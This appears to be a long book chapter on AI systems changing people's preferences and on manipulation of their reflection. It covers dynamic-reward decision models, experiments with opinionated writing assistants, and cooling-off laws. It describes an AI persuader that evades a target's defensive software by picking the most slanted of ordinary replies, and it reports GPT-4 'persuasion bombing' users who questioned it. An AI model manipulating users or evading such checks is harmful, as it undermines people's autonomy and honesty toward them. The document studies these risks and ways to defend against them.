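The paper by Carroll and colleagues that introduced Bob, the man an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, also gives a general model of these conflicts. The model builds on the Markov decision process, a standard way to represent decisions over time. At each step the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′ with some probability, and a fixed reward function scores the result.

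A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process adds the person's state of mind, θ. It consists of

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩,

where S contains the possible states of the world, Θ the possible states of mind, and A the available actions. T gives the probability of each next pair (s′, θ′), so an action can change the person as well as the world. The same event can have several scores R_θ, one for each state of mind the person could be in.

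If a single policy is best according to every θ the person could reach, nobody has to choose which θ to judge it by. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" if no such policy exists. Bob's case is ambiguous because the unconverted Bob wants no conspiracy theories even if he converts, while the converted Bob always wants them.

The paper also describes Diana, whose case is mathematically identical to Bob's. She is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. A nudge energizes her, and she then scores nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would side with Diana after she is energized but with Bob before he is converted. Since the numbers are the same, no rule that uses only the numbers can agree with these people in both cases.

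Three of the objectives they compared differ only in which time-slice supplies the scores. With Diana's numbers, Bob's case over three steps looks like this:

| Objective | Who scores each step | Always show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| Initial reward | Bob before the first step | −300 | 30 |
| Final reward | Bob after the last step | 300 | 30 |

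Real-time reward favors converting Bob if the period is long enough, though it may seem the fairest option because each Bob judges only his own moment. The unconverted Bob can object only once. Over H steps, conversion earns −100 + 100(H − 1) and doing nothing earns 10H. At two steps the totals are 0 and 20, so the system leaves him alone. At three they are 100 and 30, and conversion's lead grows by 90 points with each further step. Final reward is worse still, because it favors conversion even over a single step.

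Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people who can change once and never change back. If the changed person would give a higher average score per step than the unchanged person ever could, a system that maximizes real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will bring about the change, because the higher scores eventually outweigh any reward lost in making it. Planning only one step ahead isn't safe either. A misleading headline may get the best score today, and the system won't account for the trust it loses later.

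The score of −100 may understate how much Bob minds. If he knew the system was planning for 100 steps, he could protect himself by scoring the first exposure below −8,900. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop. Pettigrew's average has the same weakness if selves can exaggerate.

Initial reward protects Bob if he starts out unconverted. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one, and even pulls him back if he loses interest. Initial reward can also lead a system to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about a man, Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to write, and he comes to hate the life. The system then keeps him writing because the young Derek would have approved, even though he now scores every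 step at −10. Dworkin's position on Margo resembles initial reward, and Dresser's is closer to real-time reward.

The cautious alternative is to allow a policy only if every reachable version of the person would score it at least as high as doing nothing. This gives the answer most people want for Bob, but it also forbids the trainer from ever nudging Diana, because tired Diana would object. Kanwal and Tran complain that the rule would often recommend inaction in real situations, since inaction always satisfies it. Another objective maximizes the scores of one favored state of mind, such as a fully informed one, but somebody must first choose that state.

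### Judging a whole history from its end

Kanwal and Tran's own reflective endorsement constraint gives the last time-slice a veto. Let τ be everything that happens from step 0 to step T, including the person's changing beliefs and preferences as well as what the system does. A policy is allowed only if

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl.

Here θ_T represents the person's preferences at the end, and D_refl measures how dissatisfied they are with the whole of τ when they judge it by those preferences. D_refl is high if they would have preferred another readily available course. ε_refl is the amount of dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate.

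Unlike final reward, the person's final approval is a limit rather than something to maximize. The system maximizes its estimate of the person's well-being and gains nothing by making a satisfied person more satisfied. But the history being judged has shaped the person who judges it, so the system can stay within the limit either by doing what the person would have approved of anyway or by changing the person until they approve of what it did.

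Suppose the limit on dissatisfaction is 10. The system estimates that plan A is worth 80 units of well-being and plan B is worth 60. The person's dissatisfaction would be 30 under plan A and 5 under plan B, so only B is allowed. If a little persuasion along the way could reduce the 30 to 8, plan A would also be allowed, and the system would choose it together with the persuasion. Under this constraint, the system has a reason to change the person's judgment whenever their disapproval rules out a plan it rates highly, but no reason to change it for its own sake.

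Kanwal and Tran don't rely on this constraint alone. Another one concerns beliefs that influence preferences. It requires that the expected factual error in each of them, ℰ(b), must not increase:

E[ℰ(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ ℰ(bₜ).

This should prevent a system from converting Bob with false theories. It applies only to factual errors, not to moral disagreement, so it would not stop a system from recommending the novel that turns altruists into egoists. A further constraint limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. The novel could easily satisfy it, because a contented egoist may have less inner conflict than an altruist who is tempted to keep her money. The main remaining protection is the cap on how far a system may move people's preferences from a baseline.

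The verdict also depends on T, as Kanwal and Tran acknowledge when they call the constraint horizon-relative. Diana may approve of the trainer at seven in the evening, just after a run, and resent it at eleven, when she is tired again, so whoever sets T decides which of her judgments counts. Kanwal and Tran mention that a designer could instead require endorsement over a window of time. A window from seven to eleven would include Diana's resentment, but it would not help Bob if his conversion were permanent, because he would approve at every later time. To protect him, the designer would also have to describe to Bob what the system was going to do, and ask whether he approved, before it acted.

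## When the reflection is itself steered

A designer who asks Bob in advance whether he would accept becoming a conspiracy theorist has to decide how Bob should think about the question. Anyone who gives the woman who watched the campaign video a month to reconsider her support for mandatory prison terms has to make a similar decision about her. If the makers of the video planned that month, they could pick what she reads and in what order, which questions she considers and whom she talks to. This would be steered reflection, in which someone who wants a particular outcome arranges how another person thinks. If we instead required her to reflect in the right way, it would be hard to say which way is right without relying on somebody's judgment, and the test was supposed to tell us which judgments to rely on.

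### Where the standard of reflection could come from

We might look for a procedure that is right for everyone, whatever they think of it. Full information is the best candidate. It is easy to justify when it corrects a mistake about means, since a man who donates to feed hungry children would want to know if the charity's director was keeping the money. A more ambitious justification is that if there are no independent truths about value, a person who knows all the facts has nothing left to discover, and what she values is up to her.

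But the rest may be most of the problem. Suppose the woman wants burglars to suffer for what they did but also wants to be merciful. If she can't work out which matters more from the facts she has now, it isn't obvious why she could if she had all the facts.

People who propose idealized forms of reflection usually add improvements such as calm, empathy or freedom from bias, and each of these needs a defense. Anger, for example, may distort judgment, or it may be part of taking a crime seriously. Many philosophers recommend reflective equilibrium, a process of adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together, but they still have to decide how much a simple principle should count against a strong conviction. Simple theories have often turned out to be accurate in physics, but that is no reason to prefer simple values if there are no facts for values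 to match. Any detailed procedure will contain value judgments like these, and whoever writes it can slip in their own.

Alternatively, the woman could choose the procedure herself. But then, like the sect member who trusts only the founder's letters, she has no way to be wrong about the method. Some people would also choose a method that leads to their being exploited. For example, a man who is sure that no film can influence him will agree to watch anything. Others have no settled view of how they should reflect, and telling them to decide by reflecting well is circular. It is also unclear why a person's opinions about method should overrule her other opinions. If a method she likes would make her give up mercy altogether, she could reasonably conclude that the method is flawed.

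The remaining option, the procedure she would choose after ideal reflection, is circular, as we have seen. We could avoid the circularity by requiring only that people who have been through a procedure would choose it again. A month of honest study might well meet this requirement, but so might a three-week retreat that turns skeptics into devoted followers of a guru, since its graduates will say that it helped them see the truth.

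New values generally give a person a reason to be glad of whatever produced them. A brainwasher who can instill a love of paperclips can probably also instill approval of the brainwashing. Such approval is so easy to produce that requiring it rules out little except procedures people come to regret, which a competent manipulator would avoid anyway.

The earlier compromise, a method she accepts both before and after the exposure, does rule out the retreat for anyone who would have refused to go. But many different months would fit the description "a month of reading and conversation."

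### The same articles in a different order

A perfect reasoner who follows Bayes' rule ends up with the same beliefs regardless of the order in which she learns the facts. But the rule doesn't cover changes in what she values, and real people often find it harder to take in the second side of a dispute once they have made up their minds.

Suppose the woman will read ten equally good articles, five for mandatory prison terms and five against. Her support is s on a scale from 0 to 100, and each article moves it toward the article's own conclusion by

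0.006 × s × (100 − s) points.

She starts undecided at 50, where an article moves her 15 points, compared with about 1 point if she were at 98.

| Order of the ten articles | Final support |
|---|---|
| All five in favor, then all five against | 79 |
| Alternating, beginning with one in favor | 60 |
| Alternating, beginning with one against | 40 |
| All five against, then all five in favor | 21 |

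She has read the same material in each case, and nobody has lied to her or hidden anything. The formula is made up, but the pattern is familiar. Someone who falls in love with a Stoic at 22 may read Seneca before his critics and end up with a different view of life than if she had read the critics first. The difference may remain even in an idealization where she eventually reads everything.

Adding a check on her reflection can start a regress. We could have ten copies of her think for a thousand years, and accept a step in their reasoning only if another ten copies would endorse it after a thousand years of their own. But those copies could be wrong too, so we might want a third panel, or a hundred copies in each. Frankfurt's critics found a similar regress in desires about desires. In ordinary life people stop checking when it is no longer worth the time and effort, but a definition of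 *ideal* reflection can't appeal to those limits because it assumes them away.

The regress matters less for detecting exploits. For that, reflection only has to be more reliable than the woman's reaction on the night of the video, and outside the control of the video's makers.

### What a manipulator can control

A manipulator can steer someone's reflection without forbidding anything. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2015 report in which biased search results shifted people's voting preferences without their knowledge, by up to 80 percent in some demographic groups. The 2022 paper's own experiments asked Americans to choose between candidates for prime minister of Australia, so that they would start out undecided. Someone who types in her own question and reads the answers will probably feel that she looked into the matter herself.

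A moderator can also steer the woman through the questions he asks. If he asks how long a burglar should spend in prison, she will think about numbers of years and may never consider whether prison is the right response. If he then asks her to explain her answer, she may become attached to it, as people did in the choice-blindness experiments even when the answer wasn't theirs. He can also choose who she talks to. He could pick a pleasant group that agrees with her, but a single rude and badly informed opponent might work even better, because she would think she had heard the other side.

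### A persuader that sounds like a friend

AI safety researchers have argued about a slower form of steering. Suppose somebody tells an AI system to correspond with a man in their name, for years if necessary, until he adopts a certain ideology and starts spreading it to his friends. The system must also avoid anything the man's own software would flag as an attack. The man sees an ordinary, friendly exchange about ethics, and it is hard to say what his software should look for.

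One reply is that he could have an equally capable AI system read his messages first. As with the marketer's paperclip ad, this defending system could predict whatever the attacker had predicted and warn him. People who want his attention might also have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability, so an attack would cost the sender something even if the defender discovered it late.

There is a neat mathematical version of this reply. Let X be the judgment the man would reach after ideal deliberation, X′ the judgment he actually reaches after reading the attacker's message, and X″ his AI system's best estimate of X. If the system knows everything the attacker knows, K, then

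E[X″ | K] = E[X | K].

This means that the average of the system's possible later estimates equals its current estimate, as it does for any estimate that uses its information properly. The attacker therefore can't expect to push X″ in a chosen direction. If the system estimates the man's considered support for the ideology at 30 points and predicts that the message will raise his stated support to 50, then his saying 50 is no reason to change the estimate.

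The argument requires the defender to know as much as the attacker and to have some idea of what ideal deliberation would conclude. It also protects the AI system's estimate but not the man, who really does say 50 now. A system that acts on its own figure of 30 overrules him, which is uncomfortable if it is supposed to take instructions from him.

An attacker can also hide by choosing among ordinary replies. Suppose that for each message he has his system draft ten replies, all of which an honest friend might have written, and sends the one that most favors the ideology. If the push from an ordinary reply averages zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, the strongest of ten averages about 1.5. One reply that strong isn't suspicious, since roughly one ordinary reply in sixteen pushes at least that hard. But after twenty messages the defender should notice, because the total push averages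 about 31 points, while twenty unselected replies would usually add up to less than 9 in either direction.

But the defender can draw this conclusion only if it knows that honest conversation would, on average, not push the man either way. If the arguments for the ideology are better, an honest friend would push him in the same direction. To tell the two cases apart, the defender must know where honest discussion of the subject leads, which may be what the man was trying to find out by talking to people.

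The defender could instead watch for friends who stop sounding like themselves, in case an attack has already changed them. But this would treat every sincere change of mind as a possible attack. A friend's software might warn her that if she tells the man what she now thinks, his software will block her. Moral progress would depend on what the filters predicted people would say, and anyone who tried to correct a mistake in the filters would look like an attacker. It seems better to judge messages by their effects, as in the original reply, and perhaps to put off the hardest moral questions until people are competing less fiercely. Even the reply's main defender thought the problem might be too hard for civilization to cope with, although he compared it to computer security and saw nothing impossible about it in principle.

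### When an AI system helps with the reasoning

Today's AI systems already take part in people's thinking in less dramatic ways, such as finishing their sentences. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About two-thirds had a writing assistant that ran on GPT-3, now a very old model, with a hidden instruction to argue for one side. When they paused, it suggested a continuation that they could accept word by word.

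People who wrote with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as unassisted writers to argue its side. In a survey afterward, 45 percent of those whose assistant was slanted toward social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the unassisted group. The assistant slanted against social media shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction.

Some participants were probably in a hurry. The slant affected the text of people who finished in less than 160 seconds nearly twice as much as that of people who took four to six minutes. But the assistant also influenced the slower writers, who had plenty of time for five sentences. On average, participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words. Their writing leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence instead of shifting gradually as arguments accumulated,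 so Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new arguments explain the whole effect. People may partly infer what they think from what they have just written.

Few participants noticed that the assistant was steering them. Only 10 percent disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable when it shared their view, compared with 30 percent when it opposed their view.

A later study by some of the same researchers, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, tested whether warnings help. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people wrote about questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Those with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale, including people who had accepted none of its suggestions. The researchers told some participants about the bias beforehand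 and others afterward. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. Disclosing a default, by contrast, had removed a third of its effect. A general warning may do less here because people have to recognize the bias to resist it, and about three-quarters of those who received suggestions thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced.

Some of this influence could be legitimate. One suggestion was that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment, which is a real argument. But whether participants had a biased assistant was random, so in a two-path comparison some would have reached a different opinion on the other path. Neither study had people reflect for weeks to see whether the difference would disappear.

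People may also give conflicting verdicts on the same AI influence. In Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help, and 11,091 others read them without knowing which were AI-assisted. The AI made writers seem more opinionated, more competent and more privileged. Writers objected to many of these distortions, but they still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. When Röttger and colleagues trained models to reduce the distortions people disliked, people accepted the resulting text less often. So whether these writers endorse the influence depends on whether we ask them about the distortions or the finished paragraph, and someone who wanted a favorable verdict could ask only about the paragraph.

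Arguing back is not a reliable defense either. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study that logged 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants as they used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When consultants questioned a recommendation, the model supplied more statistics in its favor. If they persisted, it apologized, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. Further questions brought a wider mix of appeals. The consultants were right to question the model, but each objection gave it another chance to persuade them.

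This is weaker evidence than the writing experiments. Walsh doesn't say how often the consultants gave in. Stackpole (2026), in *Harvard Business Review*, puts the number of consultants at 244, so the 72 may be only those who tried to check the model's answers. Downes (2026) objects that the study used the 2023 version of GPT-4, and that the business case may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, the model was defending a debatable position.

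### Protecting a person's reflection

Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he at least knows the original idea is his. The woman could do the same before watching a political video, and also write down how she would like to reconsider her opinion later. This stops anyone from choosing her starting point, or from persuading her that she has always held a view they planted. But she has to know in advance that she will see the video, and writing down her opinion may make it harder for her to accept a good argument against it.

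A written record also won't stop her from changing her mind for a bad reason. In an experiment reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their own answer 33 percent of the time when the system disagreed, but only 0.3 percent when it agreed. A system that selectively disputed a person's opinions could therefore determine which ones she reconsidered. The record would at least show her afterward that all the changes had gone one way.

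Isolation is a more drastic protection. If nobody can reach her during the month, nobody can steer her with new messages. But she also loses access to facts she hasn't thought of, and to friends who would tell her that she has stopped making sense. Two groups that deliberate apart for a long time may find it hard to trust each other when they meet again, since each has to wonder whether the other wants to learn or to manipulate. Open-minded people lose the most from isolation. A fanatic who thinks he has nothing left to learn about morality can block every message and lose nothing he cares about. Isolation also doesn't remove an influence that is already inside. If the video has left her with a false picture of the typical burglary, she will still have that picture while she reflects.

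She could reflect in several ways, such as reading alone, talking with her family and attending a public debate, and trust a conclusion only if all of them lead to it. A manipulator who controls one route then can't determine the verdict. If he has a 20 percent chance of controlling each of the three routes, and these chances are independent, he has a 0.8 percent chance of controlling them all. If one company runs all three, that chance rises to 20 percent. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025) studies this situation with simulated online platforms that all favor the same candidate. On an imitation of X, 29 of 30 posts were neutral, and the other was a company "alert" about a scandal involving the opponent. Someone who used several such platforms could take their agreement as confirmation.

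Requiring agreement takes time and produces more verdicts of "no stable answer". It also does not help against a wrong argument that persuades nearly everybody, however they arrive at it.

Stepwise approval lets the woman's views change only in small steps, each of which she must understand and accept beforehand. This keeps her from suddenly acquiring the values of galaxy Joe, the enormous mind that could no longer explain itself to the man it grew out of. It also makes progress slow and would block a sudden but genuine insight. Someone patient can easily defeat it. If she will accept any change of 2 points on a 100-point scale, forty steps are enough to take her from 10 to 90, although she would have rejected the whole change at the start. Her original self could also limit the total change, but that has the same drawback as Kanwal and Tran's cap.

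Another check is whether the same method would have worked for any conclusion. If a speaker's voice and lighting would have persuaded an audience to support the opposite policy just as easily, the audience's agreement is little evidence for this one. The slanted writing assistants look suspicious by this standard, since they moved people in whichever direction the researchers chose. The check needs no theory of value, and researchers can run it by having the same persuader argue both sides. But it raises false alarms. Most people love the town they grew up in and would have loved a different one if their parents had moved, which hardly shows that their attachment is a mistake. The check also misses influences that depend on their content. The novel that turns altruists into egoists would not do so with a different message, so the check would not flag it.

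Finally, she could get help from an AI system that has no stake in her answer. The researchers who studied the consultants recommend checking a model's output outside the conversation and using separate AI "judge agents" to criticize it. This would keep the persuader from answering every objection to its case. But she would have to trust the helper, which would decide what she hears. Even a helper with no stake in prison policy may have learned to say what pleases her, its developer may profit if she keeps talking to it, and if it is a copy of the persuader it may share the same blind spots. A neutral helper that is less capable than the persuader may not see what is wrong with the persuader's case.

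She can reduce these risks by giving the helper a limited job, such as finding the facts and the best case for each side, and reaching the verdict herself. Organizers of deliberative polls try something similar with balanced briefing materials, though someone has to decide what counts as balanced.

### Living with some indeterminacy

None of these protections identifies a single correct way to reflect, but the endorsement test doesn't need one. Many useful distinctions are vague. For example, some men are clearly bald, even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a man bald.

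Reasonable ways of reflecting often lead to many of the same conclusions, though not all. The customer who bought the fitted kitchen would regret it whether she talked to her sister, read the shop's price list or spent a weekend alone going over her bank statement. Different versions of one person, after long reflection, might disagree about how much animals matter or whether beauty is worth more than comfort, but hardly any of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks.

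We can therefore extend the earlier rule for changes in order and wording to all acceptable ways of reflecting, and require nearly all of them to give the same result. This makes manipulation harder, because manipulators would have to affect most of the months the woman might reasonably have chosen, not just plan one persuasive month. Deciding which ways of reflecting are acceptable still depends partly on judgment.

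Where the ways of reflecting disagree, she may have to decide what to value, since there may be nothing further to discover. If a certain kind of reflection is predicted to make her favor harsh punishment, she is free to treat that prediction as a reason to distrust that kind of reflection. One could object that she should always bet on the ways of reflecting eventually agreeing, because if they never do, all outcomes are equally good and she loses nothing. That argument is fair if she has no idea what she thinks about prisons, but if she is already firmly convinced that cruelty is wrong, she could lose that conviction to a procedure she barely understands. She might reasonably reflect on the details of sentencing for as long as she likes, but decline any course of reflection that she expects to make her cruel.

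## Cooling-off periods and rights of withdrawal

The law gives people time to reflect on some decisions. A customer who signs a contract with a door-to-door salesman, for example, can often cancel within a few days without giving a reason. This is roughly the continuation version of the endorsement test, with real people as the subjects. The customer hears the sales pitch, time passes, and she then keeps or cancels the contract.

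Early supporters of these laws made a similar argument. Senator Frank Moss told a hearing in 1971 that a purchase would have to make as much sense "after mature reflection as it did during an energetic sales pitch" (quoted in Sovern, *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, 2014). Moss thought salesmen would then have no reason to use high-pressure tactics.

### How the rights work

In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule gives buyers three business days to cancel door-to-door sales worth more than $25. It also covers sales in places such as workplaces and hotel rooms. Sellers must tell buyers about the right both in writing and orally. *FTC Cooling Off* (2019), Elmwood Park's copy of the agency's leaflet, lists many exemptions, including real estate, insurance, and sales made entirely online, by mail or by telephone.

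The European Union's Directive 2011/83/EU is broader, giving consumers 14 days to withdraw from contracts they make online, by telephone or away from the seller's premises. For goods, the 14 days begin on delivery. If the seller never told the buyer about the right, she has up to 12 months more. This extension makes sense under the endorsement test, because if a buyer doesn't know she can cancel, keeping the contract doesn't show that she endorses it. Exceptions to the right include food that spoils quickly and goods made to the buyer's specifications.

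The customer who bought a fitted kitchen under a false deadline might get no help from either law. She learned the truth after a week, when the American period of three business days had ended. The European period would have been long enough, but there is an exception for goods made to the customer's specifications, and a kitchen built to her measurements may count. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a dispute over a fitted kitchen, that this exception applies even if the seller hasn't started making the goods. If she signed in the seller's shop, she would have no right to cancel under either law.

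Since June 19, 2026, Directive (EU) 2023/2673 has required businesses that sell to EU consumers through a website or app to let them withdraw there too. The buyer states that she wants to withdraw and then confirms it (Heywood, *EU withdrawal buttons required for consumer online contracts from June 19 2026*). Before this, buyers often had to search for a form or write an email, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update*.

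Germany's version took effect on the same day. Before the deadline, Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* reported that the Belgian government had not yet published a draft, so Belgium seemed likely to be late. But in July, K&L Gates' *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026) described the requirement as in force through local laws in every member state. If withdrawals rise now while the goods and sales methods stay the same, the effort involved must have kept some buyers from withdrawing before.

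### Cancelling afterward and waiting beforehand

A right to cancel lets a decision stand unless the person acts. A waiting period postpones the decision, and the person may have to confirm it once the time is up. A wait with confirmation is better under the endorsement test, because the person has to say whether she still wants to go ahead. A buyer who does nothing during a cancellation period may be happy with the contract, or may not have thought about it. Waiting is also the only option for acts that nobody can undo, such as shooting someone.

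American lawmakers considered both approaches. In 1970 the National Consumer Law Center published a model law under which a sale away from the seller's premises would not bind the buyer until she approved it in writing. In 1968 the House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose their terms three days before a borrower could pledge her home as security. House and Senate negotiators replaced this waiting period with a right to cancel within three days after pledging the home, but did not record why.

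A mandatory wait is more of a nuisance for people who have already made up their minds. A 1974 law known as RESPA delayed home purchases for at least 12 days after the buyer received information about the costs. Sovern recounts that angry buyers surrounded Senator William Proxmire at a Green Bay Packers game and chanted "down with RESPA". Congress later amended the law. When buyers have to confirm a purchase, a missing confirmation can also wrongly suggest that they have changed their minds, since a buyer who still wants the goods may forget to send the form.

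### What happens when people wait

Economists have used the ultimatum game to study short delays. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject very unequal offers, apparently out of anger, even though this costs them money.

Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students in Maastricht play the ultimatum game in pairs, with 10 euros to split. Half of the responders decided without a delay, and the other half spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire between seeing the offer and deciding. With the delay, responders accepted 75 percent of 2-euro offers, compared with 16 percent without it. For 1-euro offers, the figures were 66 percent and zero. The difference is large, but it rests on few decisions, because each condition had only 42 responders and many of them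 received better offers. The experiment also compared different people, each of whom decided once, so it does not show anyone changing their mind.

A larger experiment did. For *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008) recruited 1,250 people online. The proposer could offer an equal split or keep eight units out of ten. Some pairs played for cash and others for tickets in a lottery with 500-euro prizes, and a unit was worth one euro on average either way. A day after deciding, each responder received an unexpected chance to reverse the decision. These are the responses to the unequal offer:

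| First decision | Kept it a day later | Reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected, lottery | 20 | 11 |
| Accepted, lottery | 78 | 3 |
| Rejected, cash | 31 | 9 |
| Accepted, cash | 48 | 6 |

Rejections fell from 28 to 21 percent in the lottery version, a statistically significant drop, but barely fell in the cash version. One participant explained that he had first wanted revenge on the other player but changed his mind after reasoning about it. But 51 of the 71 people who rejected the offer still rejected it a day later. They may have been stubborn, or may really have thought that punishing an unfair offer was worth giving up 2 euros. About 7 percent of responders never returned to give a second decision. Oechssler and colleagues assumed that they stood by their first, much as the law assumes that a buyer who doesn't withdraw stands by the purchase.

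Research on handgun waiting periods covers far more serious decisions, but it measures only deaths. Buyers must typically wait two to seven days before they receive the gun. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compared changes in gun deaths in American states that adopted a waiting period with changes in other states from 1970 to 2014. Waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17 percent. An analysis of the years 1994 to 1998, when a federal law imposed a wait on 19 states, gave the same figure. Gun suicides fell by 7 to 11 percent, but this result did not hold once the analysis allowed for each state's own long-term trend.

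Other researchers have found better evidence that waiting periods reduce suicides than that they reduce homicides. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* describes the evidence on homicides as limited. In *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S*, Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026) use county records from 1959 to 2019 to estimate that waiting periods cut firearm suicides by 12 percent. A 2025 study, summarized in ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, estimates a reduction of about 5 percent, with the largest effects in places at least 50 miles from any state without a waiting period. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* reports that handgun suicides rose by about 30 percent after Wisconsin repealed its 48-hour wait in 2015.

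None of these researchers asked buyers whether they had changed their minds. An enraged man who wanted a gun may have calmed down, or he may have stayed angry and missed his opportunity. The evidence on suicide is a little more informative. If people's wish to die had outlasted the wait, many would presumably have bought the gun a few days later or used another method. Hadah and colleagues found no shift to other methods after states adopted waiting periods, which suggests that for many people the crisis passed. But Luca and colleagues saw signs of a partial shift in some analyses.

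Since January 2021, couples in China who agree to divorce have had to wait 30 days after applying, and either spouse can withdraw the application during that time. Both must then appear in person within another 30 days, or the application lapses. A couple who does nothing after applying therefore stays married, whereas a buyer who does nothing during a cooling-off period remains bound by the purchase.

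According to China's civil affairs ministry, registered divorces fell from about 3.7 million in 2020 to 2.1 million in 2021. But some couples had probably hurried to divorce before the cooling-off rule took effect. Divorces through the courts, where the rule doesn't apply, also rose from about 600,000 to 700,000. And the figures don't measure how many people changed their minds, because either spouse can withdraw the application while the other still wants the divorce.

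### Why few buyers cancel

In 2010 Sovern's research assistants telephoned 1,875 American businesses, mostly home improvement contractors, and 200 agreed to answer questions. Among the 155 that gave customers written notice of a right to cancel, 35 percent said that buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29 percent said that fewer than 1 percent did. Only 3 percent reported a rate of 10 percent or more. Sellers who use the worst tactics may have declined to take part, but in a consumer survey that the FTC sponsored in 1981, none of the people who had made purchases under the agency's rule had used it to cancel.

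Perhaps they were satisfied, since 78 percent said they were very satisfied with what they had bought. But 82 percent did not receive their purchase until the three days were over, so they had little new information to reflect on. People who were clearly unhappy rarely cancelled either. Before the FTC adopted its rule, a consumer council in Michigan, which already had a cooling-off law, received 68 complaints about door-to-door sales. Only seven of the buyers had asked the seller to cancel within three business days.

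Some buyers don't know that they can cancel. In Sovern's survey, 53 percent of sellers who gave only written notice said that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27 percent of those who also mentioned the right aloud. One seller avoided the subject "because psychologically you may induce a cancellation". Other buyers find cancelling awkward or tiresome, and returning a large item such as a sofa takes much more effort than signing a form. When the few less satisfied buyers in the 1981 survey were asked why they had done nothing, 27 percent said they didn't want to offend the salesperson and 19 percent said it was too much trouble.

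People also grow attached to what they own, which psychologists call the endowment effect. In one experiment, researchers randomly gave people either a coffee mug or a candy bar, and about nine in ten refused to swap. Merely holding a restaurant coupon can have a similar effect, so a buyer may feel that a kitchen is hers before it arrives. If she has also spent two weekends planning it, she may fall for the sunk cost fallacy and go ahead to avoid wasting that effort, although she can't get the time back either way. Once people have made a choice, they tend to become more confident in it and to dismiss reasons for doubt.

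Sellers can take advantage of cooling-off periods. A customer who is told she can always cancel may sign before she has made up her mind, expecting to decide later, and then never get around to it. The New Daily's *Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us* (2016) describes an Australian study in which people offered a cooling-off period almost never cancelled, even when cancelling might have been in their interest. The researchers concluded that sellers were using cooling-off periods to push people into buying.

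The earlier example of 1,000 influences shows how much this inertia matters. Suppose that 1,000 sales include 100 exploits, and that after reflection buyers reject 60 of the exploits and 90 of the legitimate sales. If only one in ten of these buyers cancels, 15 sales are cancelled, six of them exploits. The cancellation rate is then 1.5 percent, although 15 percent of buyers rejected their purchase. Of the 985 sales that remain, 94 are exploits, or 9.5 percent, compared with 10 percent at the start. So when a buyer doesn't cancel, we learn almost nothing about whether the salesman exploited her judgment.

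### Why a cancellation doesn't prove manipulation

In the same example, nine of the 15 cancelled contracts were legitimate. A buyer might cancel because a rival shop has offered her a lower price, or because she lost her job the day after signing. Some people order a dress, wear it to a party and send it back. Others have second thoughts. In the ultimatum experiment, nine of the 135 people who had accepted the unequal offer rejected it a day later, and probably no one had manipulated them into accepting 2 euros.

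The buyer needn't give a reason for cancelling, so she doesn't have to argue with the seller again. But this also means that sellers' records don't distinguish between buyers who cancelled for different reasons. A voluntary survey asking them why they cancelled would help, preferably run by someone other than the seller. It would be even more useful to ask a random sample of buyers who did not cancel why they kept their purchases, since most cases of exploitation are probably among them.

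### Whether the law should require these rights

In 2003 Colin Camerer and his colleagues defended cooling-off periods as a form of what they called asymmetric paternalism. A rule of this kind greatly helps people who make mistakes and costs everyone else little. They proposed adopting such a rule if

pB − (1 − p)C − I + ΔΠ > 0.

Here p is the share of people who make the mistake, B is the benefit to each of them, C is the cost to each of the others, I is the cost of running the rule, and ΔΠ is the change in firms' profits. Suppose that 5 percent of buyers sign on impulse and would each save 400 dollars by cancelling. The delay costs each of the remaining buyers 5 dollars, paperwork costs 2 dollars per sale, and profits don't change. The rule then produces a net gain of 20 − 4.75 − 2 = 13.25 dollars per sale. But if only one in ten impulsive buyers cancels, the benefit falls from 20 dollars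 per sale to 2, and the rule produces a net loss of 4.75 dollars per sale.

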